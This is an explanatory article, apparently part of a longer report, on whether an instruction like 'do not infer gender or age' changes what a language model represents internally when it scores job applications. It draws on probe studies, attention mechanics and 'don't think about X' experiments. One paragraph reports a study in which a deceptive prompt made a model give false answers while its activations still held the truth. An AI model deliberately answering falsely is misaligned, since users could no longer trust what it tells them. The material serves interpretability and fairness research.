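|---|---|---|
| Associated with women | 34.15 | 34.35 |
| Associated with men | 31.02 | 30.36 |

Changing the phrasing shifted readability by three to four points and the reading level by up to half a school grade. Changing the name shifted readability by less than one point, which was not statistically significant. Emails showed a similar pattern. There were only 27 resignation letters, and no effect was statistically significant among them.

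The cues ranked in the same order by probe accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe identified the register with an accuracy of 0.988 and the gender of the name with 0.717, both at the fifth of 28 layers. So a probe could detect the name's gender even though names did not detectably change the answers. As noted earlier, though, the response figures appear to come from a different model, GPT-4.

The prompt contains the name, so a program with a list of names would identify its gender every time. The probe scored only 0.717 because the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, and a name takes up only one or two of them. A probe at the name itself would probably have scored far higher. The lower score therefore reflects the averaging at least as much as any failure by the model to process names.

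The register probe detects phrasing. Its labels record which rewriting instructions GPT-4 followed, and many men write phrases like "maybe we could", so the probe's score does not establish a writer's gender. Human raters also found the versions associated with women less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 against 4.33 out of 5), so the probe may partly detect exaggerated hedging by GPT-4. When the researchers added the register direction to the model's activations, the model wrote more hesitantly, as expected if the direction represents phrasing.

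Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use register as a stand-in for gender. Part of their evidence is that both probes work best at the same layer. But one layer can hold many unrelated directions, and the paper describes the two that these probes found as largely independent. A better test would apply the name probe to requests without names and check whether its score changes with phrasing. If it does not, an instruction to ignore gender may leave the effect of phrasing unchanged.

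Even when the prompt states a person's group, a probe can find information about the group that the model makes little use of. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral-7B predict how groups such as young Democrats would answer survey questions. Each layer of this model has 32 parallel attention units called heads. A probe on the output of a single head came 21% to 31% closer to the groups' real answers than the model's own predictions did. Replacing the whole group description in the prompt with another one changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

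### False alarms

A probe can also score well by accident. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, it can fit almost any labels in its training data. The usual check is to shuffle the "woman" and "man" labels among the applications and retrain the probe. Accuracy on the test set should drop to chance. If it stays higher, something has leaked between the training and test sets, such as duplicate applications.

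A stricter version gives each first name a fixed random label, so that every Maria is "A" and every Anna is "B". A probe that predicts these labels well on new applications from the same people has memorised names. If it predicts real gender no better than these random labels, its score on real gender proves little. Testing on names that were absent from training rules out this memorisation, but a probe can still use spelling, since many women's names in English and Spanish end in "a". The text-only floor should therefore include character sequences, as Garg's does, and be tested on the same unseen names as the probe.

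Shuffling labels can't replace the floor. If Chen and colleagues had shuffled theirs, their probes would have dropped to chance, but so would a classifier based on word counts. The check would only have confirmed the undisputed connection between text and label.

Picking the best score from many places in a model can also produce false alarms. Robbani compared 1,024 attention heads by how closely the distances between groups in the activations matched the distances between their survey answers. He then shuffled the group labels many times and recorded the best head's correlation each time to see how high it could get by chance. In one shuffle out of twenty, it reached at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes, so a real result has to beat that figure rather than zero. Choosing the head on some prompt templates and measuring it on another also helps. For groups defined by age and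 political party, the best correlation was 0.74 before corrections of this kind and about 0.6 after them. Chen and colleagues also reported the best layer, but they had far fewer candidates and hundreds of test conversations, so the inflation was probably small.

Repeating a test on the same data can also mislead. Hai and Li ran their probes on pure noise, split the same sample in five different ways, and treated the five results as independent. The test then found a signal in 22% to 37% of cases, instead of the expected 5%.

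### When a probe misses information

A low probe score can mean that the information is absent or that the test was too weak to find it. Hai and Li's probes reached an AUC of 1.00 for gender, race, religion and age in all six models when every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman". When only 30% of sentences did, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, although the models had not changed.

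Simple arithmetic explains most of this drop. Suppose that a probe reads every marker perfectly, and that texts without a marker land in the middle. Pick one text from each group. The probe ranks the two correctly unless neither has a marker, in which case it is right half the time. If α is the share of texts with a marker, then

best possible AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

| Share of texts with a cue | Best possible AUC |
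|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.55 |

The measured scores were slightly below the limit because the probes had only 300 training examples. A more complex classifier cannot exceed this limit either, because texts without a cue contain no information it can use.

Small samples make low scores even harder to interpret. With 100 test texts, an AUC typically varies by about 0.06 through chance, so a result of 0.55 could easily come from a model with no signal. It could equally come from a model that detects every marker perfectly when few of the texts contain any. Hai and Li argue that a tester should call such a result "underpowered", not "unbiased". The same applies to an employer who adds an instruction, tests a probe on 100 applications and gets a score near chance. Here too, the employer needs to test the same applications without the instruction for comparison.

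A linear probe can also fail because the model stores the information in a form that no single weighted sum can read. Using a small model trained on the board game Othello, Garg found that a linear probe could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of only 0.74. Knowing who placed each disc, and ignoring later flips, is enough to reach 0.80. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, accuracy was 0.99, which shows that the model had tracked the board. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so the same direction stands for opposite colours on alternate moves, and a colour probe with fixed weights cannot correct for this.

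Nonlinear probes can in principle read such patterns, but they need more data than linear probes. In 72 comparisons with 300 examples each, Hai and Li found that a small neural network typically scored 0.015 lower in AUC than the linear probe, and another common nonlinear method scored 0.068 lower. If a nonlinear probe finds nothing in a small sample, that is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

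Finally, a probe may miss information because it reads the wrong part of the model. In the two models whose layers Hai and Li compared, the last layer was never the best one to probe when only 30% of sentences had a marker, and the best was often one of the first two. Robbani found a similar problem within layers. The residual stream sums the outputs of all attention heads, so a pattern that is clear in one head can disappear in the total. For groups defined by religion and political party, the correlation with real survey differences was 0.44 in the best head and 0.17 in the best layer of the residual stream, after the same correction for searching. Most studies of gender and age probe only the residual stream.

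## Which parts of the computation an instruction can reach

An employer can put "do not infer gender or age" before Maria's application, as in a system prompt, or after it. The order matters because of how attention works, and several of the effects of order follow from the arithmetic of attention alone.

### Information moves only forwards

Attention at each position mixes information from that position and earlier ones, and the weights in this mix come from a score s for each token:

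weight on token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sᵢ)), where i is the current position

Tokens after position i get a weight of zero. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (Patel, Jain and Bhalla, 2026) calls the resulting rule prefix invariance. If two texts are identical up to some position, the model's results up to that position must be identical too, whatever comes next. This holds however many layers the model has, because the first layer at "Maria" uses only the input numbers for "Maria" and the tokens before it, and each later layer uses only what the previous layer produced at those same positions.

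If the instruction comes after the name, the activations at "Maria" are the same as they would be without it. A tester who probes at the name will therefore get the same accuracy with and without the instruction, even if the instruction works perfectly.

Rounding can break the rule that later tokens don't affect earlier ones. Patel and colleagues studied a fast eight-bit number format in which 32 neighbouring tokens share a scale. A large value at a later token makes the scale coarser, and a small value at an earlier token may then round to zero. In Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, they compared predictions from a long text with predictions from its earlier part alone. The most likely next token differed in 0.42% of cases, against 0.015% with ordinary 16-bit numbers. An instruction in the same group of 32 tokens as the name could change the name's activations in this way, but the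 change would depend on the size of the values in the group, not on what the instruction asks for.

### When the instruction comes first

An instruction placed before the name "Maria" doesn't change the name's input embedding, the list of numbers that enters the first layer, because the model looks this up from the token alone. (Some older models, such as GPT-2, also add numbers for the token's position, and an earlier instruction would shift that position.) From the first layer onwards, attention at "Maria" can draw on the instruction, so every later activation there can differ.

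Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that by the end of an instruction, a model's activations already contain information that helps it carry out the instruction. They gave OLMo-2, a family of open models, instructions such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly", followed by an animal. They saved the activations at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. Then they gave the model only a meaningless filler token and the animal's name, and replaced the filler's activations with the saved ones. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Replacing the activations in two layers at once helped more than the combined effect of replacing them in each layer separately.

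The model had therefore summarized the instruction before it reached the animal's name. "Do not infer gender or age" may leave a similar summary at its full stop, which the model could attend to when it processes "Maria". But these experiments used instructions to do something, and a prohibition may work differently. They also measured the answer, which could improve without any change in how the model processes the animal's name.

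| Part of the computation | Instruction after the name | Instruction before the name |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding of "Maria" | Cannot change | Cannot change |
| Activations at "Maria" after the first layer | Cannot change | Can change |
| Attention to "Maria" from tokens after both | Can change | Can change |
| What later layers do with the information | Can change | Can change |

If an employer puts the sentence in both places, every route in the table is available, but the model might not use any of them.

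### Turning attention away from the name

In the first layer, an instruction can do almost nothing to make later tokens attend less to "Maria", because the attention score between a later token and "Maria" depends only on those two tokens and the distance between them. The instruction can increase that distance if it stands between them, and its own tokens take a share of the attention. If the last of 400 tokens weighted them all equally, adding an eight-token instruction would reduce the weight on "Maria" from 1/400 to 1/408, or by about 2%. From the second layer on, the representations of later tokens contain information from the instruction, so their attention scores for the name can change as well.

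Even if attention to the name were completely blocked, the name could still influence the output. If the name is at the top of a résumé and the instruction is at the bottom, hundreds of tokens in between may already contain information from the name, and the instruction cannot change them. *CASE* (2026) makes the same point about models that write out their reasoning. Setting the answer's attention scores for an instruction to minus infinity stops the answer from drawing on the instruction directly, but the instruction can still affect the answer through the reasoning tokens in between.

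### Changing what the model does with the information

An instruction can also leave the information in place and change how later layers turn it into an answer. This probably happens in a case that Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. They asked models whether statements were true, after a prompt that told the model to be honest, told it to be deceptive, or did neither. Llama-3.1-8B's answers about simple affirmative statements were correct 97% of the time with the honest prompt and 10% with the deceptive one.

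The deceptive prompt changed the activations just before the answer, most sharply around layers 10 to 15 of 32. Linear probes could still predict the answer that each prompt called for. Under the deceptive prompt, that answer is the reverse of the truth, so the truth could also be read from the activations. The researchers suspect that later layers switch the output word, but they acknowledge that probes can't prove this.

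This may overstate how much information survives an instruction to ignore something. A model can reliably give the wrong answer only if it has worked out the right one. But it could score Maria fairly from her qualifications without ever working out her gender.

### Why the name stays readable

In both orders, later tokens can still access the name. In the first layer, attention to "Maria" uses the name's input embedding, which no instruction can alter. Softmax also gives every earlier token a weight above zero, although very small weights can round to zero on a computer.

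In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result about the last token, where the model produces the score. For a standard model with random starting weights, two different prompts give different activations at that token with probability one, and ordinary training preserves this. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same final activation. The result applies to two prompts that contain the same instruction but different names, such as "Maria" and "Mario".

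The researchers also built a program that recovers a prompt from its activations. Given one layer's activations at every position, it tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activations, then moves to the next. It would recover "Maria" from an application whether or not the prompt told the model to ignore her gender.

The proof has exceptions, such as a model that rounds its numbers heavily or gives two tokens identical embeddings. More importantly, it doesn't establish how large the difference is. The proof would hold even if the difference were only in the ninth decimal place, which no probe trained on a few thousand varied applications would detect.

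### A toy calculation

An invented example shows how much an instruction can weaken a signal without hiding it. Let g be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and suppose that one number at the final position is

x = a × g + noise

Here a is the strength of the gender signal. The noise stands for everything else that differs between applications, and it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. A probe guesses "woman" when x is above zero. For a woman, it is right whenever the noise is greater than −a, and the calculation for a man mirrors this, so

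probe accuracy = Φ(a / 0.2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability. Suppose also that the model adds half of x to the applicant's score. The average gap between women and men is then 0.5 × 2a, which is simply a.

| Signal strength a | a / 0.2 | Probe accuracy | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.60 points |
| 0.2 | 1 | 84% | 0.20 points |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 60% | 0.05 points |
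| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

An instruction that reduced *a* from 0.6 to 0.05 would remove eleven twelfths of the gap, which an employer might reasonably call a success, but a probe would still be right 60% of the time. Probe accuracy is also a poor measure of strong signals. Halving *a* from 1.2 to 0.6 halves the gap, but accuracy falls only from almost exactly 100% to 99.9%.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which makes weak signals easier to find. Suppose 100 of them each carry the signal at a strength of 0.05, with independent noise. In their sum, the signal is 100 times as large but the noise is only 10 times as large, so accuracy rises to Φ(2.5), or 99.4%. Shrinking the signal and the noise by the same factor would not affect accuracy.

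The instruction could instead leave a at 0.6 and stop the model from adding x to the score. The gap would close completely, and the probe would be just as accurate. This is blocking, as defined earlier, whereas lowering the value of a is weakening.

### The instruction mentions gender and age

The instruction "Do not infer gender or age" puts the words "gender" and "age" into a prompt that may not have contained them. It is the same for every applicant, so it adds no information about whether a particular applicant is a woman. It could, however, shift the model's activations by the same amount for an applicant named Maria as for one named Mario.

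In the toy example, suppose the instruction adds 0.6 to x for everyone. The average is now 1.2 for women and 0 for men. The old probe, with its threshold at zero, still identifies women correctly but is right about men only half the time, so its accuracy falls from 99.9% to 75%. The signal is as strong as before, and a new probe with its threshold at 0.6 is again 99.9% accurate. Every applicant's score rises by 0.3, so the gap between women and men stays the same. A tester who used only the old probe, or compared only Maria's scores with and without the instruction, would wrongly conclude that the instruction had affected the treatment of gender.

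Mentioning gender could also change the signal. Later tokens that have picked up information from the word "gender" may attend more to "Maria", because the name is relevant to that word. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) offers indirect evidence that instructions can gather information in this way. It tested models that take several kinds of input and told them which kind to rely on. The models became much worse at following this instruction when attention was blocked between cues in the inputs and the words naming the kind to use. Blocking attention between the cues and words about the answer's format made little difference.

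The same mechanism could help the employer, since a model may need to identify gender-related information to discount it. The architecture allows the signal to grow or shrink, so only measurement can show which happens. For example, in tests on Anthropic's Claude models, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found weaker traces of a concept when the model was told not to think about it than when it was told to think about it.

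### How the trace of a prompt fades

The distance between the instruction, the name and the score also matters. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, October 2026) measured how quickly a prompt's trace in the activations fades as more text follows. Xiang used 400 pairs of short prompts, some differing in one word and others being paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. Xiang followed both prompts in a pair with the same Wikipedia passages, so any remaining difference between the activations had to come from the prompts.

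In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference beyond the first layers shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens t that followed:

difference ∝ t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

With α at 0.6, a trace 1,024 tokens after the prompt is 8% of its size at 16 tokens. Changing one word and changing the whole sentence left traces that faded at almost the same rate. Variation from the passages themselves did not fade, so the trace became harder to detect against it. After 512 tokens, a linear probe could no longer detect a one-character change in the prompt from the activations of the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B. The trace may still have been present, so this result is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues.

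Xiang attributes the fading mainly to dilution. If attention were spread evenly, a 20-token prompt would receive 17% of it after 100 further tokens and 2% after 1,000. The tokens in between partly compensate because they carry traces of the prompt to later tokens. They don't yet contain these traces in the first layer, where the trace faded faster, almost in proportion to 1/t.

To test this explanation, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt in Pythia-160m just enough to offset dilution under even attention. In the model's eleventh layer, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to the start of the following passage lowered α only to 0.53. Xiang also proved that the trace must eventually fade almost as fast as 1/t, but for trained models the proof applies only to texts far longer than those in the experiments.

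Training made the prompt's trace fade faster. Untrained models with the same architecture mostly had exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5, because tokens in the passage kept passing the trace on. In Pythia-160m, the change happened within roughly the first billion training tokens.

The traces of the name and the instruction should both fade as more text follows them. Suppose the instruction ends 800 tokens before the score and Maria's signature comes 10 tokens before it. If both traces followed the power law with α at 0.6, the instruction's would have shrunk about 14 times as much as the name's. If the name were at the top of the résumé and the instruction at the end, the name's trace would shrink more.

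This calculation probably exaggerates the effect in hiring. Xiang's passages were unrelated to the prompts, so attending to the prompts would have done little to help predict later tokens. Scoring an applicant depends on both the application and the instructions, so the model is more likely to attend to them. The measured exponents also come from small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and Xiang notes that this training could change the rate.

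Instruction-trained models can still stop following instructions. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and made it write 2,048 tokens. Only 31% of the answers were entirely in French, compared with 94% when Xiang boosted attention to the instruction. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 84% without a boost.

An application can repeat gender cues, which gives them an advantage over a single instruction. Its hobbies and phrasing may suggest a woman long after the name's influence has weakened. The model's own words can also repeat a cue. When small models wrote freely after different prompts, a classifier that saw only the generated text could no longer identify most differences between the prompts after 512 tokens, but it still identified the prompt's language with 81% to 84% accuracy. Each new word followed text already in that language. Similarly, a model that writes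 "she has led two teams" before giving a score adds another gender cue just before the score. An instruction that only stops the model from writing "she" would remove this cue, so even this instruction could affect the score.

The order of the instruction and the text can matter even over short distances. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that when models had to classify a single sentence, moving the instruction away from that sentence lowered every tested model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. The move had no effect on reasoning questions. One sentence is too short for the instruction's influence to fade much, and the study suggests that models treat a lone sentence without an instruction next to it as text to continue.

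A system prompt differs from a user's message in formal status as well as position, so the effect of position is hard to isolate. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separated the two by moving a paragraph of advice that could lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Moving it from the system message to the start of the user's message changed only its status, and moving it from the start to the end of the user's message changed only its position. Position had the larger effect. An employer who has tested the instruction only at the top of the prompt therefore can't assume that it works equally well at the bottom.

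### Whether a model "cannot help" representing gender

A language model's architecture guarantees that "Maria" and "Mario" start as different numbers (unless their embeddings are identical), that an instruction after the name does not change the activations at the name, and that later tokens can draw on the name. Together with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, this means that some difference between the names almost certainly reaches the last token. A model would carry a difference between two meaningless product codes in the same way, so the difference does not guarantee that a model that has read "Maria" represents a woman. By Harding's criterion, a pattern represents gender only if the model also uses it for its task and the pattern can be wrong, and the architecture guarantees neither condition.

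Experiments are needed to find out whether the difference at the last token is large enough to decode, whether it aligns with the difference between other women's and men's names, and whether it changes the score. The answers may vary between models, prompts and tasks, and between gender and age.

Training could change most of this, because it changes the weights through which every instruction acts. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that models form summaries of instructions before any instruction training, but that this training enables the summaries to select how the model processes the query. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) compared models before and after further training on particular behaviours. For some behaviours, much of the change was concentrated at a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as parts of the system prompt. If a developer trained a model on many applications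 that all begin with "do not infer gender or age", the model might therefore learn to store a strong signal at that sentence that changes how it produces scores.

Such training doesn't necessarily remove anything from the activations at the name. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained OLMo 2 7B on 2,000 news texts labelled as written by a person or by an AI, mixed with ordinary conversations. On newspaper articles from a different source, the sensitivity of the model's answers rose from about zero to the equivalent of an AUC of about 0.94. The results of probes on the text itself hardly changed, so the model had mainly learned to use information it already had. On short chat messages, the same training made its answers worse than chance. A model trained to disregard gender in résumés might likewise fail to do so, or even overcorrect, in conversations with customers.

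Training can also change how a model processes text. Laubrock compared how well OLMo 2 judged negated statements, such as a claim that a city is not in a certain country, before and after assistant training. The trained version judged them better, and in the lower layers most of the improvement came from the activations at the statement. This was still true when the question came after the statement. The question could not have caused the change in those activations, because the model had not yet reached it.

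A developer could therefore change how a model processes "Maria" even when an employer's instruction comes too late to do so. But removing all gender information would make the model worse at writing ordinary sentences about people, because it could no longer use what names suggest.

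## Experiments that tell a model not to think about a concept

Telling a model not to think about a concept could strengthen the trace of that concept in the model's activations, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Several research groups have measured the effect of such instructions. Most chose a harmless concept, such as bread or aquariums, that was unrelated to the model's task.

### Copying a sentence without thinking about aquariums

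*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that several later groups copied. The prompt tells Claude to write a given sentence and nothing else, and either to think about aquariums while writing it or not to think about them. Claude writes the same sentence in both cases, so a consistent difference between the activations at the sentence's tokens must come from the instruction.

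To find a direction for "aquariums", the study took the activation just before the model's answer to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average activation for the same request with many other words in place of "aquariums". It then compared this direction with the activation at each copied token using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align, regardless of their length. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Directions for unrelated words provided a baseline.

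The trace of the concept was weaker under "don't think" than under "think", but in most Claude models it stayed above the baseline. The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. By the final layer, which determines the next word, the trace had returned to the baseline in recent models such as Claude Opus 4.1 but not in the older Claude 3 models.

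Promising a reward or punishment for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. Pairs of statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller gap or none, so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to a negative word near "aquariums".

The study suggests a simple explanation. Some attention heads probably pick up earlier words fairly indiscriminately, which would carry a trace of "aquariums" to every later token. The instruction may then mark certain words as more or less worth attending to. A later test on 14 open models fits this explanation, because the gap appeared even in a model with 0.27 billion parameters and showed no clear trend with size.

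Anthropic's experiment could not establish whether "don't think" itself raised the concept above the baseline, because the prompt also contains the word "aquariums", and mentioning a word may raise the concept regardless of the instruction.

### A control that never mentions the concept

In July 2026 a researcher repeated the test on Gemma 3 27B and added a third prompt that asked for the sentence without mentioning any concept. The experiment covered 50 concepts and 50 sentences.

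One measurement used a decoder that turns a single activation into a written description. When Gemma was supposed to think about blood, for example, one description included "a crimson stain". GPT-4.1 then scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 for how clearly they referred to the concept. This measurement used eight of the concepts and 16 of the sentences.

| Prompt | Average score per token | Average of the highest score in each response |
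|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the concept | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Concept never mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

For Gemma, forbidding a concept was almost the same as never mentioning it. The little that remained under "don't think" came from isolated tokens.

Cosine similarity gave the same order, but the differences were small compared with the variation among unrelated words. Anthropic's method for finding directions also worked poorly on Gemma at distinguishing text about a concept from unrelated text when the concept word was missing. The researcher therefore mostly used directions taken from the concept word in short sentences. Claude and Gemma may really differ in how much of a forbidden concept remains, but some of the difference could come from the measurement methods.

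Under "think", Gemma changed the sentence it was asked to copy in 712 of the 2,500 responses, usually by working the concept into it. Under "don't think", it changed only four, and in all four the original sentence already contained the forbidden concept. When the concept was bread, Gemma rewrote "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" as "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". When it was snow, "covered with snow" became "covered with white", and when it was plastic, bubble wrap became "cushioning air pockets".

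These four responses resemble Maria's case more closely than the rest because the concept was already in the text. To avoid the concept, Gemma broke an explicit instruction to copy the sentence. It could hardly have replaced "bread" without registering it, and a reader can still guess that bread was in the oven. Similarly, a model might write "the applicant" instead of "she" because it has registered Maria's gender. The researcher excluded all inexact copies from the activation analysis, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly Gemma represented bread while avoiding the word.

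### Twenty-five open models

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, gave the copying task to 25 open-weight models of 4 to 744 billion parameters, using ten concepts. One of their measures, *Engage*, is how far "think about bread" raises the concept above its level without any instruction. Another, *Suppress*, is how far "do not think about bread" pushes it below that level. Both are relative to the ordinary variation between sentences:

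Engage = (average under "think" − average without instruction) / standard deviation without instruction

Suppress = (average without instruction − average under "do not think") / standard deviation without instruction

Suppose the reading for bread has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 without an instruction. If "think" raises the mean to 22, Engage is 6, and if "do not think" lowers it to 9.6, Suppress is 0.2. The researchers averaged each measure over the ten concepts and reported the layer with the highest result.

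| Model | Engage | Suppress |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Nearly every model could raise a concept, most by a large amount. Suppress scores ranged from −0.35 to 1.45 and were usually close to zero. As with probes, picking the best layer inflates the scores slightly. The negative score for Qwen 3-Coder means the concept stayed above its no-instruction level, on average, at every layer the researchers measured.

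A Suppress score near zero isn't necessarily a failure, because the instruction may have had little to remove. A sentence about a crowded bus, for example, has almost nothing to do with bread. Most models brought the concept down to about the level it would have had if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

The choice of measure also affects how much of the concept seems to remain. Kowalski and colleagues used the projection, which depends on the size of an activation as well as where it points:

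projection = size of the activation × cosine similarity

In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, activations under a "do not think" instruction pointed slightly more towards the concept than activations without an instruction. They were also smaller, so their projection onto the concept's direction stayed roughly the same. A researcher would therefore find a trace of the concept using cosine similarity but almost none using the projection.

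Most models could also adjust a concept's strength when the prompt specified an intensity from 1 to 4, but none could follow a prompt to think about a concept only at a particular layer. An employer therefore can't expect to target one step of the computation with an instruction, such as the point where information from "Maria" reaches the score. An employer also couldn't predict a model's degree of control from its size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and oldest models, had the highest overall score, and in most families newer models did worse than older ones.

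### Storing "avoid bread" in another form

A reader of the study by Kowalski and colleagues objected that a low reading for bread doesn't necessarily mean the model has dropped the concept. To follow the instruction, the model may need to keep something like "avoid bread" in its activations. This representation may lie along a different direction from the one for bread as a topic, in which case a probe for the topic would miss it.

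The researchers agreed that this was possible. They said that producing a different internal state in response to an instruction was within the spirit of what they wanted to measure, and that separating the two explanations would probably require more fine-grained tasks. The critic thought this weakened their conclusion, because the results might show only that different prompts lead to different representations, which is a weaker finding than that the model can control its activations.

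What the model stores matters to an employer. If it stores "avoid gender", that would be the same for Maria and Mario, so it could not by itself cause a gap between their scores. But "this applicant is a woman, but avoid using that" would differ between them, and later layers could still use the difference. A probe trained on ordinary mentions of gender might miss this second form, though a newly trained one could find it.

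In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) also found traces of forbidden concepts in Claude models, using a different tool called the "Jacobian lens". For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated which change in an activation would make the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. The lens lists the words that an activation most inclines the model to use.

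When the models copied text without any instruction about the target concept, it almost never reached the top of this list. It appeared there often under "think about", less often under "don't think about", and less often still under "ignore", though even then more than without any instruction. Mentioning a concept could raise it almost as much as an instruction to focus on it, so some of its appearances under "don't think about" and "ignore" may come from the mention and not from the prohibition.

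The lens also picked up words for the mental task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the list included "thinking" and "imagine" as well as "orange". This makes it more plausible that a model could store "avoid bread" as well as "bread", although in this example the model was told to think about something rather than avoid it.

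### The white bear effect

Psychologists showed in 1987 that people who try not to think about a white bear may end up thinking about it more. If language models behaved the same way, the instruction "do not infer gender or age" could make gender more prominent.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their prompts gave a topic, such as a trip to Paris, and an instruction, such as "Do not mention the Eiffel", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word next.

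In most models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of intervening text. The effect was strongest when the intervening text was about the same topic and weakest when it repeated earlier content. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect, and sometimes the opposite effect. The researchers switched off attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 of them typically accounted for at least 80% of the effect. Early layers tended to make the forbidden word less likely, while some heads in the middle layers made it more likely.

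These results are weak evidence that prohibitions backfire. A word often becomes more likely for a while after a text mentions it, even if nobody has forbidden it. Mann and colleagues compared the same prohibition at different distances, and their neutral prompts left out the instruction, so they did not separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it. A prompt that mentioned the Eiffel Tower without forbidding it would have helped separate the two. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, had also not been trained to follow instructions.

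In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) measured activations in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an instruction to include a white bear or not to mention one. Probes detected the concept most strongly when the prompt asked for it, less strongly when the prompt forbade it, and least when the prompt left it out. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it.

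Forbidden concepts still scored much higher than absent ones. Part of this difference is expected because some probes averaged the activations over all tokens, including the words "white bear". When the researchers used only the last token, the difference peaked at layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers.

The instruction controlled the model's wording. Llama used the forbidden term in none of its answers, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention the concept and 48% when the prompt asked for it. But the content of the answers was still very slightly closer to the forbidden concept than it would have been without the instruction. When the prompt forbade mentioning self-harm, for example, the answers often discussed crisis management and safety planning.

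### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to forget something it has already read is closer to Maria's case, because the unwanted information is in the text. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing values for up to 46 categories, then asked for the latest value in each. The value for "visual art" might change from "Braque" to "Pollock" and then to "Basquiat". As the number of updates grew, accuracy fell towards zero, at first mainly because the models returned older values. Larger models declined more slowly.

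The researchers then inserted instructions such as "Forget all the previous updates to visual art" shortly before the final updates. With 100 updates per category, these instructions improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and they made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate. Errors also began to cluster around the values just before the instruction. Because the instruction comes after the earlier values, it cannot change their activations. It can only change how later tokens use them, and it mostly failed to do so.

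A fake exchange worked better. The researchers inserted a user question about the current values, an invented assistant answer, and a new user message containing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then performed as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45, probably because the exchange made the earlier values look like part of a finished task. An employer can't separate Maria's name from her qualifications this way, because both are in the application the model has to score.

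Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and newer models may do better. The task was unusually hard, because each category had up to 399 old values that the model could mistake for the correct one. Maria's gender isn't a possible answer when the model has to give a score from 1 to 10, so it may be easier or harder to disregard than those old values. The study still shows that a plain instruction to forget can fail when the information is in the text.

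### Gender comes with the application

In the copying tests, only the instruction introduces the concept, whereas Maria's application indicates her gender through her name, and possibly through her hobbies and phrasing, even if the employer adds no instruction.

| | Copying tests | Maria's application |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the concept | The instruction | The name and other cues |
| Level without an instruction | Close to zero | Whatever the cues produce |
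| What the model has to do | Avoid bringing the concept in | Weaken or block information from the text |
| Meaning of a return to the no-instruction level | Success | No effect |

The last row shows why success on the copying task doesn't carry over. In the toy calculation earlier, the gender signal was 0.6 without an instruction. An instruction that brought the signal "back to baseline" would leave it at 0.6 and the gap between Maria and Mario unchanged. The employer needs the signal to fall below its no-instruction level, which is what Suppress measures. But the low Suppress scores don't prove that models would fail with gender, because the signal for bread was already so weak that there was little to remove. The concepts were also simple, concrete things, whereas gender may be spread more widely through a model's activations.

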